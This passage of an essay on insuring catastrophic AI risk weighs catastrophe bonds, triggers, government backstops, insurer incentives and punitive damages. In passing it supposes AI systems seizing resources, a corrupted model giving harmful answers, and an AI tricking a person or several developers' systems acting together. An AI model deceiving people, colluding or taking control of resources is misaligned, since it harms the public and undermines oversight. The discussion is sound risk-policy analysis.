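Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that AI developers sell catastrophe bonds directly to investors. They assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and that developers would pay them 10–14% a year, which covers the expected loss plus four to six times that amount for the uncertainty. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support roughly $350–500 million in bonds. Reti and Weil expect that regulation and greater confidence could expand the market to $3–5 billion within years.

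The 2% is an assumption rather than the result of a model of AI losses. The top of the initial range is only a third of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors over pirated books. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he could benefit from such a market. The proposal still has an advantage over compulsory insurance, because investors hand over the money before the catastrophe and payment does not depend on an insurer staying solvent.

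A trigger must establish that a covered AI system caused a large enough disaster during the bond's term. Someone other than the developer and the investors should be able to confirm this quickly. Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger. With each, the payout may not match the developer's loss, a problem known as basis risk.

- **Court-awarded damages:** The bond pays when courts order the developer to pay more than a stated amount. This matches the developer's liability closely, but the Three Mile Island litigation lasted 24 years. Investors would not want their money tied up for that long.
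- **A measurable event:** The bond might pay if a model is offline for more than 24 hours, or if an AI system takes control of resources above a threshold. Payment is fast, but a corrupted model could stay online and give harmful answers for weeks without setting off the outage trigger. Conversely, a 25-hour outage over a holiday might trigger the bond and cost hardly anything.
- **Industry losses:** The bond pays when AI losses across the industry exceed, say, $5 billion. A developer that owed $900 million after a $4 billion event would receive nothing. Analysts would also have to decide which losses AI caused.

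Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers. A measurable event could move the money into escrow, where a neutral party holds it until a court decides who is liable. This keeps the money safe, but victims still have to wait for the ruling. One reader of the article called the trigger conditions the hard part and asked what would happen if an AI system tricked a person into helping, or if systems from several developers acted together. A bond contract would have to cover such cases before anyone could price it.

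### What a bond's price reveals

If investors bought AI catastrophe bonds, it would be tempting to treat the price as a measurement of the risk. The coupon, though, combines the loss that investors expect with the extra return they want for bearing it. If a triggered bond loses all its principal, then approximately:

coupon above the safe return = annual chance of the trigger + extra return for risk

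A 12% coupon could reflect a 2% chance of loss and a 10% extra return, a 6% chance and a 6% extra return, or a 10% chance and a 2% extra return. The buyer sees only the coupon and cannot tell from it how likely a loss is.

The extra return depends partly on when the loss would come. Hurricanes have little effect on share prices, so hurricane bonds help investors diversify. Reti and Weil point out that an AI catastrophe would probably lower AI share prices, so investors would lose on the bonds at a particularly bad time. They might therefore want 12% from an AI bond and 6% from a hurricane bond even if they thought each had a 2% chance of a loss. Some could offset this risk by betting against technology shares, which would lower the coupon even if the chance of a catastrophe stayed the same.

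Reti and Weil write that a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would signal that the risk may be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they disliked the trigger or feared being unable to resell the bonds. A successful sale would also prove little about the risk. If every investor relied on the same company's risk model, the price would repeat that model's estimate, including its mistakes.

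Bond prices also leave out the worst outcomes. An investor who expects human extinction to make money worthless has no reason to demand a higher coupon for that risk, because she would be no better off holding cash. A bond could therefore carry a low coupon even if its buyers thought extinction fairly likely.

A change in price can still be useful. If coupons rose sharply after the release of a new AI model while those on other bonds stayed the same, an insurer would have good reason to ask what investors had learned. But the price reflects both what investors believe and how much risk they will accept. Validating a probability would require comparing many such prices with what later happened, and catastrophes are too rare for that.

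### A government backstop for AI

Trout would have the government act as reinsurer or guarantor for losses that private insurers cannot cover at all. A government can borrow after a disaster and repay the debt over decades, so it doesn't have to hold $100 billion in reserve beforehand. That makes it the strongest candidate for solving a shortage of capital, although, like private insurers, it does not know how likely a catastrophe is.

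Pricing the guarantee therefore raises the same difficulty as pricing a policy. Suppose the government promises to pay $50 billion after an AI catastrophe. The expected cost is $50 million a year if the annual chance is 0.1%, and $2.5 billion if it is 5%. A government that charged developers $500 million a year would be overcharging them in the first case and subsidising them heavily in the second, and it could not tell which case applied. It could avoid setting a price by recovering the money afterwards, as the US terrorism programme does, but careful companies would then help pay for losses caused by a careless one.

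A government that refuses to create a backstop may still subsidize AI developers. If developers expect it to rescue victims anyway, they already have some free protection, a problem economists call charity hazard. A formal scheme could at least set a deductible, charge for the guarantee and require inspections.

The US Department of Energy already covers the entire liability of the companies that run its nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion per accident, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department can fine these contractors for safety violations, and directors and employees who knowingly break the rules can face criminal penalties. Because no insurer monitors the contractors, public officials have to enforce safety. An AI backstop that covered losses from the first dollar would also need public enforcement.

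### Would insurers make developers safer?

Insurance can weaken a company's incentive to be careful because someone else pays for the losses, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurance can also strengthen that incentive if the insurer charges safer customers less or refuses unsafe ones. Which effect is larger depends on how careful the company would have been without insurance.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion of assets has a 1% annual chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. A safety measure costing $300 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $500 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying for society. But an uninsured developer can lose only its $10 billion, so the measure reduces its own expected losses by just $50 million a year, and the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

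| Arrangement | What the measure saves the developer each year | Worth $300m to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50m | No |
| Full cover at a price that ignores safety | $0 | No |
| Full cover at a price that follows the risk | $500m | Yes |
| Liability and cover capped at $50bn, at a price that follows the risk | $250m | No |

A developer too poor to pay for a catastrophe has only a weak incentive to prevent one. Insurance removes even that incentive if the premium ignores safety, but corrects the problem if the premium follows the risk. A low cap undoes some of that correction. In this example, the cap would have to exceed $60 billion before the developer chose the safety measure, which is the case against setting the cap at whatever insurers offer.

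The insurer must also know that the measure halves the risk. If it believed that the measure reduced the risk by only a tenth, it would offer a discount of $100 million, and the developer would refuse. Reti and Weil's bonds have the same weakness, because each developer's coupon would vary with an independent index of its safety practices, and nobody has shown how many points on such an index correspond to halving the risk of catastrophe.

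Insurers can influence safety without that knowledge by requiring specific precautions. If an inspection shows that a single employee could copy a developer's most dangerous model, the insurer can require a second person's approval for copying without knowing the annual chance of theft. Trout expected in 2024 that competition would not prevent such supervision for the largest risks, because insurers would have to pool their money and could then afford inspections and safety research together.

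His later article is more cautious. It collects cases in which insurers charged too little to gain customers, or encouraged box-ticking, alongside cases in which they reduced harm. It finds that insurers have the most potential to reduce harm in catastrophes that injure outsiders, since unharmed customers may keep buying from a dangerous company. But it concludes that the right kind of AI insurer is unlikely to appear unless lawmakers intervene. The nuclear insurers who supply the best examples work alongside a regulator that can refuse a licence, so their record shows that insurers can add to public regulation but gives little reason to think they could replace it.

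### Losses that no scheme could compensate

Every arrangement described here moves money from people who still have it to people who have suffered a loss. If a catastrophe destroyed much of the world's economy, investors, insurers and governments would all be poorer at the same time, and a promise to pay $100 billion might be worth little. Human extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. Another reader of Reti and Weil's article objected that the catastrophes people fear most would leave no courts, no measurement and no industry to settle a claim.

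*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends charging companies for uninsurable catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, by expanding punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Suppose an AI accident causes $100 million of damage and had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion. A court could add $10 billion to the award to reflect the larger loss the developer risked. Developers would then have a reason to prevent disasters that nobody could sue them for afterward.

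The court would need evidence for the 1-in-1,000 figure, and a tenfold error in it would move the award to $1 billion or $100 billion. The developer might also be unable to pay. The method also depends on a smaller accident coming first, so it would not help if a developer's first serious accident were the catastrophe itself.
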